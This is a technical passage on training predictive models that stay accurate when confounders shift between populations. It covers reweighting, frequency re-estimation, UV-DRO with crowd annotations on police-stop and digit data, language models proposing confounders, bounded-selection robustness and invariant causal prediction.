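The training distribution is $P(c)\,P(y\mid c)\,P(x\mid y,c)$, so multiplying by $w$ turns it into $P(c)\,P(y)\,P(x\mid y,c)$, where the label and confounder are independent. In the invented data, men in New York and women in Los Angeles get a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56, and everyone else gets 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Each of the four groups then counts as 250 people. After weighting, half the people in each city write "makeup", so the word's coefficient is 0, and a model that receives only the words gives people who write "subway" a 70% probability of living in New York.

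The method assumes that $P(x\mid y,c)$ stays fixed, that the overall frequency of each label stays the same or is known, and that every label occurs with every value of the confounder. It needs no other information about the test population. But the 100 people in the two rare groups now have half the total weight, so chance patterns in their tweets influence the classifier more. Discarding examples avoids these large weights but would leave only 200 people. In Landeiro and Culotta's tests on the film reviews, where positive reviews of horror films are scarce, discarding examples scored about 10 points lower than the other methods.

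*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for text classifiers trained on several sources, provides more recent support for this approach. In its experiments, removing the correlation between source and label from the training data was still a strong baseline when that correlation shifted.

### Features that mix label and confounder

Reweighting works in the example because each word depends on either city or gender. Suppose instead that "terrifying" appears in 60% of positive and 20% of negative reviews of horror films, and in 10% of positive and 20% of negative reviews of other films. If genre and verdict are unrelated and half the reviews are of horror films, the word appears in 35% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones, so the reweighted model uses it as evidence of a positive review. If horror films instead make up 10% of positive reviews and 90% of negative ones, the word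 appears in 15% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones. It is then evidence of a negative review, but the model still uses it as evidence of a positive one.

Puli therefore adds a second step, which looks for a summary of the features such that, once the summary is known, the confounder adds no information about the label in the reweighted data. He proves that predictions from such a summary do at least as well on average as always predicting the label's base rate, however the label and confounder are linked. In a simulation with two mixed features, ordinary training was 84% accurate on the training distribution and 39% accurate after the link reversed, while the two-step method was 71% and 58% accurate. Puli tested the method on simulated data and images, so the results don't show how well it works on text.

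Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases*, argue that adjusting the training data alone is insufficient. They consider a single feature that depends on both label and confounder, $x=\beta_y y+\beta_c c+u$, where $u$ is noise. A linear model predicts $\hat{y}=bx$. With all variables centred on zero, its expected squared error is

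$$\mathrm{Var}(y)+b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)-2b\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)$$

Both $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)$ depend on the covariance of $y$ and $c$ in the test data, so the error changes with that covariance even if $b$ comes from perfectly adjusted training data. Suppose $\beta_y$, $\beta_c$ and all the variances are 1. Training on $x-c$ gives $b=0.5$. On unadjusted test features, the model's error is 0.35 when the correlation between $y$ and $c$ is 0.8, and 1.15 when it is −0.8, which is worse than always predicting the average. If we subtract $c$ from the test features too, the error is 0.5 in both cases.

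This fix requires knowing the confounder at test time, which is often possible in medicine, where clinics know a patient's age and sex, but not for anonymous tweets. The result is consistent with the "subway" example. When a single feature mixes information about the label and the confounder, a model cannot use one without the other, but a text has thousands of words, and a model can ignore those that reflect gender. Sun, Murphy and colleagues (2023) consider such a separation more plausible for rich data like images and long texts in *Beyond Invariance*.

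### Re-estimating the frequencies from unlabelled text

Sun and colleagues object to ignoring the confounder at all. If the new population also has a link between gender and city, "makeup" is still useful there, though it may point to the other city. Their method learns the new link from unlabelled test examples:

1. Train a model on the training data to predict label and confounder together, $P_s(y,c\mid x)$, and check that its probabilities are calibrated.
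2. Count how often each combination occurs in training, $P_s(y,c)$.
3. Start by assuming that the test frequencies $P_t(y,c)$ equal the training ones.
4. For each test example, compute the probability of each combination under the current frequencies:

$$P_t(y,c\mid x)\propto\frac{P_s(y,c\mid x)}{P_s(y,c)}\,P_t(y,c)$$

5. Average these probabilities over all test examples to get new frequencies, and repeat steps 4 and 5 until they stop changing.
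6. Add up the final probabilities over $c$ to predict the label.

Steps 4 and 5 are a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard method for estimating quantities that depend on unobserved variables. Suppose only 10% of the men in the invented test population live in New York. New Yorkers are now mostly women, so the share of users who write both "subway" and "makeup" has risen from 20% to 30%, a change that can be measured even though nobody has labelled these users. The first round of the two steps raises the estimated share of New York women in the population from 5% to 5.9%, and further rounds bring it to the true 45%.

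| Share of men who live in New York | Ordinary training | Back-door adjustment or reweighting | Re-estimated frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (as in training) | 74% | 70% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 10% | 26% | 70% | 74% |

Sun and colleagues found the same pattern on chest X-rays, with a patient's sex as the confounder. Models trained in the ordinary way got worse as the link between sex and the label changed, while methods that ignore the confounder performed about the same throughout. Sun and colleagues' own method did best when the link was strong in either direction.

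Like reweighting, the method assumes that $P(x\mid y,c)$ is fixed and that the training data contain every combination of $y$ and $c$. It also needs a batch of examples from the new population, and features that distinguish the combinations. If New Yorkers start to write "makeup" more often, the procedure will treat the change in vocabulary as a change in who lives there. Without calibration, the X-ray results were worse and more variable. Landeiro and Culotta had tried a similar joint model without steps 3 to 5, and on the tweets it was up to 30 points less accurate than their adjustment. This makes sense because summing $P_s(y,c\mid x)$ over $c$ only gives the ordinary $P(y\mid x)$.

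Sun and colleagues also report accuracy on two text datasets for the combination of label and confounder where it was lowest. Re-estimating frequencies raised this accuracy on one dataset and reduced it on the other. For CivilComments, where the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, it was 68% with ordinary training and 75% with re-estimated frequencies. Logit adjustment, which changes the training objective so that the model learns as if all combinations were equally common, reached 79%. Discarding examples until all combinations were equally common reached 77%. For MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, ordinary training reached 69%, re-estimation 64%, logit adjustment 76% and discarding examples 68%. Re-estimation aims at accuracy over the whole test population, so it can reduce accuracy on a rare combination. On both datasets,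 someone who needs good accuracy on every group would do better with logit adjustment.

### Language models

Back-door adjustment can be used with features other than word counts. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) applies it to clinical notes from two institutions, with the institution as the confounder, and also uses sentence embeddings from a language model as features.

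Tests on generative models have so far measured the problem more than the remedies. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned three Llama models on data with a spurious correlation at a level of 10% or 90%. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the models' average accuracy on one instruction-following task was 40.1% at the 10% level and 37.1% at the 90% level. All three models did worse at 90%, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, dropped the most, from 42.4% to 38.2%. The average drop is small, and results on one task are weak evidence about others.

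How useful a remedy looks also depends on how severe the test is. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) inserts artificial tokens into reviews and news articles and completely inverts their link with the label in the test set. The tweets from Congress shifted much less, so the accuracy lost by ignoring the confounder may matter more there.

### Choosing and recording the confounder

Adjusting for a variable can also do harm if it barely affects the text. Landeiro and Culotta explain this with a linear model. Suppose $y=\beta_0+\beta_1x+\beta_2c$ and $c=\delta_0+\delta_1x$, leaving out noise. A regression that omits $c$ then estimates the slope of $x$ as

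$$\beta_1+\beta_2\delta_1$$

The error is the product of the confounder's link with the label, $\beta_2$, and its link with the feature, $\delta_1$. In Yelp reviews, a classifier could hardly tell men's writing from women's, so $\delta_1$ was close to zero for gender. Adjusting for gender slightly worsened predictions of whether a review was positive, whereas adjusting for the type of business improved the F1 score by up to 20%.

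Errors in the recorded confounder weaken the adjustment. Landeiro and Culotta deliberately assigned the wrong gender to some Twitter users in the training data. With the original records, adjustment raised the F1 score from 0.78 to 0.82, but much of this benefit disappeared as the errors increased. The original records probably contained errors too, because the researchers had inferred gender from first names.

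Incomplete records of the confounder are sometimes enough. Sun and colleagues trained a model to fill in the missing values and concluded that accuracy barely drops, but this is true for only two of their four datasets. When the confounder was recorded for one training example in 16, the lowest accuracy for any combination fell from 79% to 67% on CivilComments and from 85% to 77% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

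## Police stops in New York and asking people what is missing

The repairs to text classifiers all needed a record of the confounder for at least some training examples. When nobody has recorded it, Srivastava and colleagues propose asking people to guess it. Their method, UV-DRO (distributionally robust optimisation over unmeasured variables), has three steps:

1. Annotators see the features and the label of each training example, and write in their own words what else might explain the case.
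2. Software turns each answer into an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together.
3. Training picks the model with the smallest error on the group of examples it serves worst, where the features and the answers define the possible groups.

The most realistic test of the method uses police stops in New York. A model trained mostly on stops in Manhattan predicts arrests in Brooklyn.

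### Which groups count

ERM minimises the average loss. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the largest expected loss over a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible test distributions:

$$\min_f\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}\ E_Q[L(y,f(x))]$$

The result depends on which groups $\mathcal{P}$ includes. Srivastava and colleagues include every group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the training population. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the model is trained to perform as well as possible on the fifth of that population where it performs worst.

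To see why the choice of groups matters, suppose officers gave the same reasons for 100 stops, 20 in Brooklyn and 80 in Manhattan. In each borough, 10 of the stops led to an arrest. A model that receives only the officers' reasons has to make the same prediction for all 100.

| What defines the groups | Worst error rate if the model answers "no arrest" | Worst error rate if it answers "arrest" |
|---|---|---|
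| Features and label | 100% | 100% |
| Features only | 20% | 80% |
| Features and borough | 50% | 87.5% |

If groups can depend on the label, 20 stops that the model got wrong can form a group. Both answers then have a worst error rate of 100%, so training does not favor either. Plain DRO over $x$ and $y$ is too pessimistic because it allows $P(y\mid x)$ to change almost arbitrarily. Groups based on features alone correspond to covariate shift, and they do not capture that "no arrest" is wrong much more often in Brooklyn. If groups can also depend on the borough, a group can consist entirely of Brooklyn stops, but it must contain arrests and non-arrests in the proportions found there, because $P(y\mid x,c)$ is assumed to stay fixed.

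### Why annotators need the label and the model doesn't need the answers

An annotator's guesses can be wrong in individual cases as long as they follow the right distribution, $P(c\mid x,y)$. In the example, half of the 20 arrests and an eighth of the 80 stops without an arrest took place in Brooklyn. If an annotator guesses "Brooklyn" at random for half of the arrests and an eighth of the other stops, many of the guesses will be wrong, but the resulting group will have about 20 stops, half of which led to an arrest, the same rate as in the real Brooklyn stops.

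An annotator who doesn't see the label can only guess "Brooklyn" for a fifth of the stops. About 20% of those stops will have led to an arrest, the same as for the rest, so the guesses add no information beyond the features.

When people use the model, they don't know the label yet, and guessing $c$ from $x$ alone would again add nothing. UV-DRO therefore trains a model that takes only $x$ as input. The answers are used only during training, where they affect how much each error counts. The drawback is that the model never learns $P(y\mid x,c)$, so in the example it still predicts "no arrest" everywhere.

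### The cutoff and the smoothing term

The worst expected loss over groups of share $\alpha$ or more equals

$$\min_{\eta}\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[(E[L\mid x,c]-\eta)_+\big]+\eta$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The number $\eta$ is a cutoff. Cases with an expected loss below it count as zero, so training concentrates on the worst ones. For the answer "no arrest", the expected error is 0.5 in Brooklyn and 0.125 in Manhattan. With $\eta = 0.125$, only Brooklyn's excess of 0.375 counts, and the formula gives 5 × 0.2 × 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5, as in the table.

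In real data, hardly any two examples have the same features and the same free-text answer, so there is no group over which to average the loss. Using each example's own loss instead would bring back plain DRO over $x$ and $y$. Srivastava and colleagues assume that cases with similar features and similar answers have similar expected losses, and minimise

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\big(L_i-\sum_j(B_{ij}-B_{ji})-\eta\big)_+^2\Big)^{1/2}+\frac{\kappa}{n}\sum_{i,j}\big(\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert+\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert\big)B_{ij}+\eta$$

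Here $B_{ij}$ is the amount of loss moved from example $i$ to example $j$, with a penalty that grows with the distance between them. If the model makes a single mistake among similar cases that it gets right, the loss can spread to those cases with little penalty, so the mistake hardly matters. Loss from a cluster of mistakes can't spread this way because the neighbours have high losses too. The constant $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty. When $\kappa$ is zero, all losses average out and the result is ERM. When it is very large, no loss moves and the smoothing has no effect.

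The squares make the formula more conservative than the original definition. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it can also guard against groups as small as $\alpha^2$, or 4% of the training data.

### How good the answers have to be

Write $R$ for the worst-case loss measured with the true missing variable, $\bar\theta$ for the model trained on the annotators' answers and $\theta^*$ for the best possible model. Srivastava and colleagues prove that

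$$R(\bar\theta)-R(\theta^*)\le (K_1K_2-1)\,R(\theta^*)+\frac{\kappa M}{\alpha}\,(K_2A_1+A_2)$$

$K_1$ is the most that distances can stretch when the true variable is translated into answers, and $K_2$ is the same for translating back. $A_1$ and $A_2$ measure how far the translated values are from the actual ones on average, and $M$ is the largest possible loss. Annotators therefore only need to describe Brooklyn stops in similar terms, and in different terms from Manhattan stops, even if they never write "Brooklyn". Noise in the answers matters more when $\alpha$ is small, because the second term is divided by $\alpha$.

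The bound describes good answers, but calculating it requires the true variable, so a user cannot use it to check whether a particular set of answers is good enough. The researchers took three precautions to keep the error small. They had each annotator describe many examples, so that someone who writes "turn" instead of "rotate" does so throughout. They produced the embeddings with software known to place sentences with similar meanings close together. They also averaged the distances over two answers per example.

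### False answers about pregnancy

The first test of UV-DRO uses simulated patients. A doctor wants to know whether a patient is pregnant ($y$), for instance before prescribing an acne drug that can harm a fetus. The model's inputs are the patient's own report, $x_1$, and a clinical measurement, $x_2$. Adolescents are more likely than adults to lie to doctors about sexual activity, so age is an effect modifier that changes how reliable the report is. In the simulation, $x_1=cy$, where $c$ is 1 for an honest patient and −1 for a dishonest one, and $x_2=y+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance 4.

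Srivastava and colleagues drew $y$ from a normal distribution. For our own calculation, we simplified their set-up so that $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal odds. Least squares trained on a population with 5% false reports then gives the report a weight of 0.86 and the measurement a weight of 0.05.

| Model | Squared error with 5% false reports | Squared error with 80% false reports |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on both features | 0.18 | 2.64 |
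| Clinical measurement only | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The same guess for everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model that uses both features does worse than the measurement alone once about 24% of reports are false, and worse than a constant guess above 30%. Any model that uses the report at all has an error above 0.80 when half the reports are false. If the share of false reports could be anything, the safest linear model therefore ignores the report. Ignoring it makes predictions worse for honest patients, raising the error on the training population from 0.18 to 0.80. A model trained on the adolescents would also do better for them, reaching an error of 0.55 by treating a report as evidence of the opposite.

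In the simulation, UV-DRO shifted weight from the report to the measurement and had lower test error than ERM over a wide range of training populations. The improvement disappeared when the researchers drew $c$ without using the label.

However, this simulation is a poor test of whether UV-DRO is better than plain DRO. Because $y=cx_1$, the report and $c$ together determine the label, so groups based on $x$ and $c$ can be as extreme as groups based on $x$ and $y$. The other two experiments compare the two methods.

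### Upside-down digits

The second experiment uses logistic regression on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers turned some of the training images and all of the test images upside down. Orientation matters for the label because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9.

In the first test, UV-DRO was given the true value of the missing variable. When 5% of the training images were upside down, it was about 15 percentage points more accurate than the other methods, and it stayed more accurate until 60% were upside down.

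The test with crowdworkers used 4,000 training images, of which 10% were rotated, another 10% had a part erased and the rest were unchanged. The workers saw each image with its correct label and answered the question "What transformation do you think happened to the image?" Their answers mostly separated the three kinds of image. They were mainly confused by rotated 8s, which look like ordinary 8s.

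| Training method | Accuracy on upside-down digits |
|---|---|
| ERM | 43% |
| DRO without annotations | 41% to 43% |
| UV-DRO with shuffled annotations | 42% |
| UV-DRO with annotations | 48% |
| UV-DRO with the true variable | 52% |

The control shuffles the annotations so that each answer is attached to the wrong image, but leaves the objective and its settings unchanged. The gain then vanishes, so it must come from what the annotators wrote. The annotations provided a gain of 5 points, compared with 9 from the true variable.

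### From Manhattan to Brooklyn

The third experiment uses records of stops that New York police made from 2003 to 2014 under stop-and-frisk, a controversial policy of stopping, questioning and sometimes searching people. The features are reasons officers gave for a stop, such as "furtive movements", and the label is whether the stop led to an arrest. The missing variable is the borough. The training set had 2,000 stops, 80% in Manhattan and 20% in Brooklyn, and all the test stops were in Brooklyn.

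Crowdworkers read a description of each stop, including the person's race and gender, and learned whether it ended in an arrest. They then wrote down what they thought had led to the stop and its outcome. Srivastava and colleagues hoped that social and demographic explanations would differ between boroughs, though they did not expect the workers to guess the borough itself.

Logistic regression trained with ERM was correct on 60.5% of the Brooklyn stops, compared with 62% for UV-DRO with annotations. When UV-DRO used the true borough instead of annotations, it beat ERM by just under 4 percentage points. DRO without annotations and UV-DRO with shuffled annotations did no better than ERM.

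The researchers also checked whether the annotations contained information about the borough. A classifier that predicted the borough from the officers' reasons was right for 61.3% of stops. Adding the annotators' words raised this to 64.8%, but adding the arrest outcome instead raised it to 65.9%. The annotators had seen the outcome, so their words may have contained little information about the borough beyond whether there was an arrest. Training UV-DRO with the outcome in place of each annotation would have tested this, but the researchers don't report doing so.

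The two experiments with annotators show that human answers can improve robustness, but the gains are small and come from simple models trained on a few thousand examples. The researchers also knew the hidden variable in advance, so they could choose a test population in which it had shifted. In the digit experiment, they told annotators in the question to look for a transformation. A hospital that doesn't know what is missing from its records couldn't give annotators such a hint or check their answers against the truth.

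### Blind spots and prejudices

UV-DRO can only protect against differences that show up in the annotators' answers. A layperson who reads that a pneumonia patient with asthma survived might write "young" or "a mild case". If nobody writes "intensive care", the answers won't distinguish patients who received it from those who didn't, and UV-DRO will guard against the wrong change. A doctor would do better, but even the pneumonia team had missed two similar patterns.

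Annotators' prejudice is harder to detect than their ignorance, because a prejudiced answer can sound like a good explanation. In one example from Srivastava and colleagues, police stopped a Black man after someone reported him as suspicious, but did not arrest him. Both annotators mentioned race, and one wrote that the person who reported him was racist. Across all the annotations, words such as "discrimination", "racist" and "homeless" were associated with Brooklyn, while "gang", "armed" and "weapon" were associated with Manhattan. This could reflect a real difference in policing, but it could also reflect what annotators assume when they read a person's race and the outcome of the stop.

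Suppose annotators attributed every arrest of a Black man to gangs, regardless of what the officers wrote. Their answers would then partly sort the stops by race, and training would protect the model against a change in the racial mix instead of a change of borough. The model never receives the answers as input, but the annotators' prejudice would still affect which errors training penalizes most.

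The researchers tested the effect of worse annotations by shuffling between 2% and 75% of them. In both experiments, accuracy fell roughly in line with the share shuffled. But shuffling creates random errors, which a second annotator can help to average out, whereas averaging preserves a prejudice that both annotators share.

### Asking language models instead

A language model can answer the annotators' question at far lower cost. Most of the 2025 and 2026 attempts to use one this way were designed to estimate a treatment's effect rather than make predictions in a new population, but that also requires finding out what is missing.

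In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) gave four models summaries of four published health studies and asked them to name three unmeasured confounders for each study.

For a study of smoking and lung scarring, all four models suggested workplace dust and genetic risk, which the study had not measured. Xiang and colleagues judged the suggestions plausible but could not check whether any of them confounded the results. At least one was not a confounder. For a study of Alzheimer's drugs and survival, one model suggested how faithfully patients took the drugs, but this can vary only after treatment begins, so it cannot have influenced who received them.

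Other evaluations rely on experts in a way that hides shared blind spots. *SurroPilot* (2026), a platform for analysing clinical trials, scores language models by how well their choice of variables agrees with that of human experts, so a model would lose points for naming something the experts had overlooked. In *LLM-based Agents for Automated Confounder Discovery and Subgroup Analysis in Causal Inference* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2025), agents pick confounders such as high blood pressure and diabetes from illnesses already recorded in a Taiwanese insurance database, and experts then review the choice. This can save experts time, but it doesn't find variables missing from the data.

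*Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and has the language model invent the missing data:

1. The model names a confounder that the dataset lacks. For a study of job training, it suggested access to childcare, a criminal record and employment history.
2. It chooses a type of distribution for this variable and estimates the distribution's parameters for each person from their features, treatment and outcome. Software then draws a value.
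3. The model guesses the outcome each person would have had with the other treatment.
4. A statistical test checks whether treatment is independent of the two outcomes, given the recorded and invented variables. If not, the procedure returns to the first step.

The second step resembles the annotators' task in UV-DRO, and it would work if the model's distribution of the confounder given everything else matched the true one. The test in the fourth step cannot establish that match, because it relies on outcomes that the same model made up. The results are also less consistent than claimed in the text. By our count of the main results, adding the invented confounders reduced the error in 59 of 80 comparisons and increased it in 20. One estimator's error on new people in the job training data rose from 0.15 to 0.32 with confounders from GPT-4o and fell to 0.07 with confounders from DeepSeek-R1.

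A plausible suggestion may also do little to improve a model's fit. *VIGOR+* (Zhu, 2025) asked a language model what might confound the link between being the heavier of two twins and dying within a year. The first suggestion, how well the placenta worked, made medical sense but hardly improved the fit of a statistical model. After two rounds of feedback, the language model proposed the quality of prenatal care, which passed the test for fit. But twins share their mother's prenatal care, so it is hard to see how it could determine which of them is heavier. A variable can therefore pass a test for fit even when the causal graph gives good reason to reject it.

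### Limiting the effect of variables nobody can name

Epidemiologists use the E-value to discuss unmeasured confounding without naming a confounder. It is the smallest risk ratio that a confounder would need to have with both the exposure and the outcome to explain away an association. For an observed risk ratio $RR$ above 1, the E-value is $RR+\sqrt{RR(RR-1)}$. One of the studies that Xiang and colleagues used found that an industrial pollutant raised the risk of high blood pressure by a factor of 2.41. This gives an E-value of 4.25, which few plausible confounders would reach.

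Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, bring a similar idea to prediction. Let $S=1$ if a member of the target population enters the training data. They assume that

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\le\frac{P(S=1\mid x,y)}{P(S=1\mid x)}\le\Gamma$$

Selection can depend on the recorded features to any degree, but among people with the same features, it can depend on the outcome only up to a factor of $\Gamma$. Each probability $P(y\mid x)$ in the target population therefore lies within a factor of $\Gamma$ of its value in the training data. When $\Gamma=1$, the two values are equal and only covariate shift remains.

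In the bookshelf example, the risks of 26% and 44% swap places in the town of screen readers. A $\Gamma$ of 1.7 covers this change. A $\Gamma$ of 2.2 also covers the town with free dental care, where even $P(y\mid x,c)$ changes. UV-DRO offers no guarantee there because it assumes this probability stays fixed.

To find the worst case at a given $x$, training sorts the possible outcomes by their loss. Those above the $\Gamma/(\Gamma+1)$ quantile get a weight of $\Gamma$ and the rest get $1/\Gamma$. With $\Gamma=2$, the worst third of outcomes count double and the others count half. Sahoo and colleagues show that this is equivalent to minimising the average of

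$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}L+\Big(1-\frac{1}{\Gamma}\Big)a(x)+\Big(\Gamma-\frac{1}{\Gamma}\Big)\big(L-a(x)\big)_+$$

The function $a(x)$ is a cutoff like $\eta$ in UV-DRO, except that each $x$ has its own. One neural network learns the predictions and another learns the cutoffs.

A separate cutoff for each $x$ stops the method from spending all its caution on the cases with the largest errors. Sahoo and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of people. The outcome is 4 or −4 in the first group and 10 or −10 in the second, and two thirds of the outcomes in each group are positive. Three quarters of the people belong to the second group. Putting two values of $\Gamma$ into their formulas gives these predictions:

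| Method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| Separate cutoffs, Γ = 1.25 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| One cutoff, Γ = 1.25 | 1.33 | 2.19 |
| Separate cutoffs, Γ = 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| One cutoff, Γ = 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

If biased selection might have inflated the share of positive outcomes, both predictions should move towards zero. They do so with separate cutoffs. With one cutoff, the first prediction never changes, and at $\Gamma=1.5$ the second group's prediction is lower than the first's, even though its outcomes follow the same pattern on a larger scale.

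### What the caution costs

Protecting against the worst case can still produce poor predictions. We can use squared error to calculate the safest predictions for the bookshelf example and compare them in two of the towns. For UV-DRO, we assume that the annotators recover everyone's social position perfectly and that $\alpha$ is at most 0.5.

| Method | Predicted risk, many / few shelves | Error in the training town | Error in the town of screen readers |
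|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 26% / 44% | 0.219 | 0.252 |
| Bounded selection, Γ = 1.7 | 44% / 50% | 0.238 | 0.248 |
| UV-DRO | 50% / 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| The training average for everyone | 35% / 35% | 0.228 | 0.228 |

Both robust methods barely improve on ERM in the new town, and predicting 35% for everyone beats them in both towns. They push predictions towards 50% because in their worst case more people have gum disease and the outcome is harder to predict. Their guarantees are correct but cover towns that may not exist. UV-DRO's worst case is a town where everybody has a low social position. Bounded selection's worst case has higher risks at every shelf count, even though the actual change raises one risk and lowers the other.

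Bounded selection did better on real data than this example might suggest. Sahoo and colleagues trained a model to predict anxiety and depression scores using the Household Pulse Survey, an American online survey with a response rate of 2% to 10%. They tested it on 423,807 people from a telephone survey with a response rate of 44%. Earlier research had found implausibly high rates of anxiety and depression in the online survey, perhaps because people who respond differ in ways that nobody measured. Raising $\Gamma$ above 1 reduced the error on the telephone survey and increased it on the online one. Separate cutoffs also worked better than a single one. The telephone survey had not measured the same score that year, so the researchers estimated it from a related question, which makes the test less direct. But the shift between the surveys already existed, whereas experimenters created the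 shifts in the tests with digits and police stops.

A second test was to predict how long 19,571 intensive care patients would stay, using training data resampled so that some lengths of stay were too common. Again, a larger $\Gamma$ reduced the error on the original population, while a single cutoff made little difference.

Choosing $\Gamma$ is the hard part. In the survey experiment, the error on the telephone survey began to rise again once $\Gamma$ became too large, and a team cannot find that point from the training data alone. A team that had labels from the new population could find the point, but could also train the model on those labels.

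Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, split the unknown quantity into parts that are easier to judge. They use unlabelled text from the new population to estimate a language model's loss there, then add a margin for whatever the model cannot observe, such as who wrote a text:

$$\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu$$

The data determine two parameters: $\sigma$, how badly the observed variables predict the loss, and $\nu$, how much the observed text differs between the populations. The user has to choose the other three. $C_Y$ is how much the omitted variables would help predict the loss, $C_D$ is how much they would help tell the populations apart, and $\rho$ is how closely those two contributions are related. If any of these three is zero, the omitted variables cause no error. Lin and colleagues suggest judging which values are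 plausible by comparing the omitted variables with observed ones. If some labels from the new population are available, the user can also calculate from the observed loss how strong the omitted variables would have to be.

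## Sixteen public datasets where causal features did worse

Robust training needs a limit on how much the new population can differ, and the training data cannot supply one. Researchers who work on invariant prediction hope to avoid needing this limit by finding features whose relation to the label stays the same in every environment. They expect the causes of the label to be such features. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 prediction tasks in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*. On every task, models trained on all available features did at least as well in a new population as models trained only on causes.

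### Why causes should transfer

Suppose a label depends on its direct causes through a fixed mechanism, $y=f(x_{\text{causes}})+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of the causes. If smoking damages gums in this way, it does so equally in towns with many smokers and towns with few, so a model that has learned $f$ works in both. Bookshelves have no such effect on gums, so a landlord can break their association with gum disease by fitting shelves in every flat.

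The formal version of the argument is minimax. Like DRO, the causal predictor minimises the largest expected loss, but it does so over every distribution that interventions on the features could produce, however drastic they are. If a model relies on a feature that doesn't cause the label, an intervention can push that feature arbitrarily far and make the model's error arbitrarily large, while the causal predictor's error stays at the level of the noise.

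According to Nastl and Hardt, this result requires that the features include every direct cause of the label and that the new population differ from the old one only through interventions on the features. The result also concerns only the worst case. After a mild shift, a model that also uses non-causal features may do far better. In their simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift.

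### Searching for a stable relation

Researchers rarely know all the causes, so several methods compare environments to find stable relations. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen published in 2016, tests feature subsets. A subset $S$ passes if $P(y\mid x_S)$ appears to be the same in every training environment, and the method returns the features that all passing subsets share. It assumes that the environment doesn't affect the label directly and that at least one subset has a stable relation to the label. The linear version also assumes that the noise is independent of the features and has the same distribution everywhere. With 25 features there are more than 33 million subsets, so an exhaustive search soon becomes impractical.

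Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, replaces the search with training. The model turns the features into a representation $\varphi(x)$, and a predictor $w$ turns the representation into a guess. With $R^e$ as the average loss in environment $e$, IRM solves

$$\min_{\varphi,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\varphi)\quad\text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R^e(w\circ\varphi) \text{ for every } e$$

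If the training data included both the original bookshelf town and the town of screen readers, a representation that kept the shelf count would violate the constraint, because the same count would lead to opposite best predictions in the two towns. IRM assumes that some useful representation satisfies the constraint. A related method, risk extrapolation (REx), adds a multiple of the variance of the $R^e$ to their sum, which discourages a model from doing well in one environment by doing worse in another.

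Anchor regression, from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, is a compromise between ERM and causal prediction for linear models. Let $r=y-b^\top x$ be the prediction error and $\bar r_e$ its mean in environment $e$. The method minimises

$$E\big[(r-\bar r_e)^2\big]+\gamma\,E\big[\bar r_e^{\,2}\big]$$

With $\gamma=1$ this is ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on errors that are systematic within an environment. This protects against shifts in the same directions as those between the training environments, but up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as large. Anchor regression allows unmeasured confounders as long as they don't influence which environment a case comes from.

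A relation can be stable without being causal. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* discusses models that estimate age from chemical marks on DNA. The marks track age fairly well across many tissues, although they have no effect on chronological age.

### When a hidden cause moves

The minimax argument fails if one of the label's causes is missing from the features. Bellot and van der Schaar (2020), in *Generalization and Invariances in the Presence of Unobserved Confounding*, illustrate this with a small linear system. With $c$ for the hidden cause, it reads

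$$x_2=-c+e_2,\qquad y=x_2+3c+e_y,\qquad x_1=y+x_2+e_1$$

Here $x_2$ causes the label $y$, $y$ causes $x_1$, and $c$ confounds $x_2$ and $y$. The causal predictor is $\hat y=x_2$. The table shows our own calculation of the squared error when $c$ and the three noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1 in training, and one variable then rises by 5.

| Predictor | No shift | $x_2$ rises | $x_1$ rises | $c$ rises |
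|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10 | 10 | 10 | 235 |
| Least squares on $x_2$ | 5.5 | 61.8 | 5.5 | 61.8 |
| Least squares on $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.8 | 2.2 | 18.7 | 2.2 |

The causal predictor's error is still guaranteed to stay the same when the features change, but that error is 10, because the predictor ignores what the features reveal about $c$. When $c$ changes, the causal predictor does worst. Least squares on both features has a higher error than the causal predictor only when the mechanism behind $x_1$ changes. Without $c$, the causal predictor's error would be 1, whatever happened to $x_1$ and $x_2$.

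The hidden cause also undermines IRM. Suppose $e_2$ has a variance of 2 in a second training environment. The best slope for $x_2$ alone is then −0.5 in the first environment and 0 in the second, so no single slope is optimal in both, and the causal slope of 1 isn't optimal in either.

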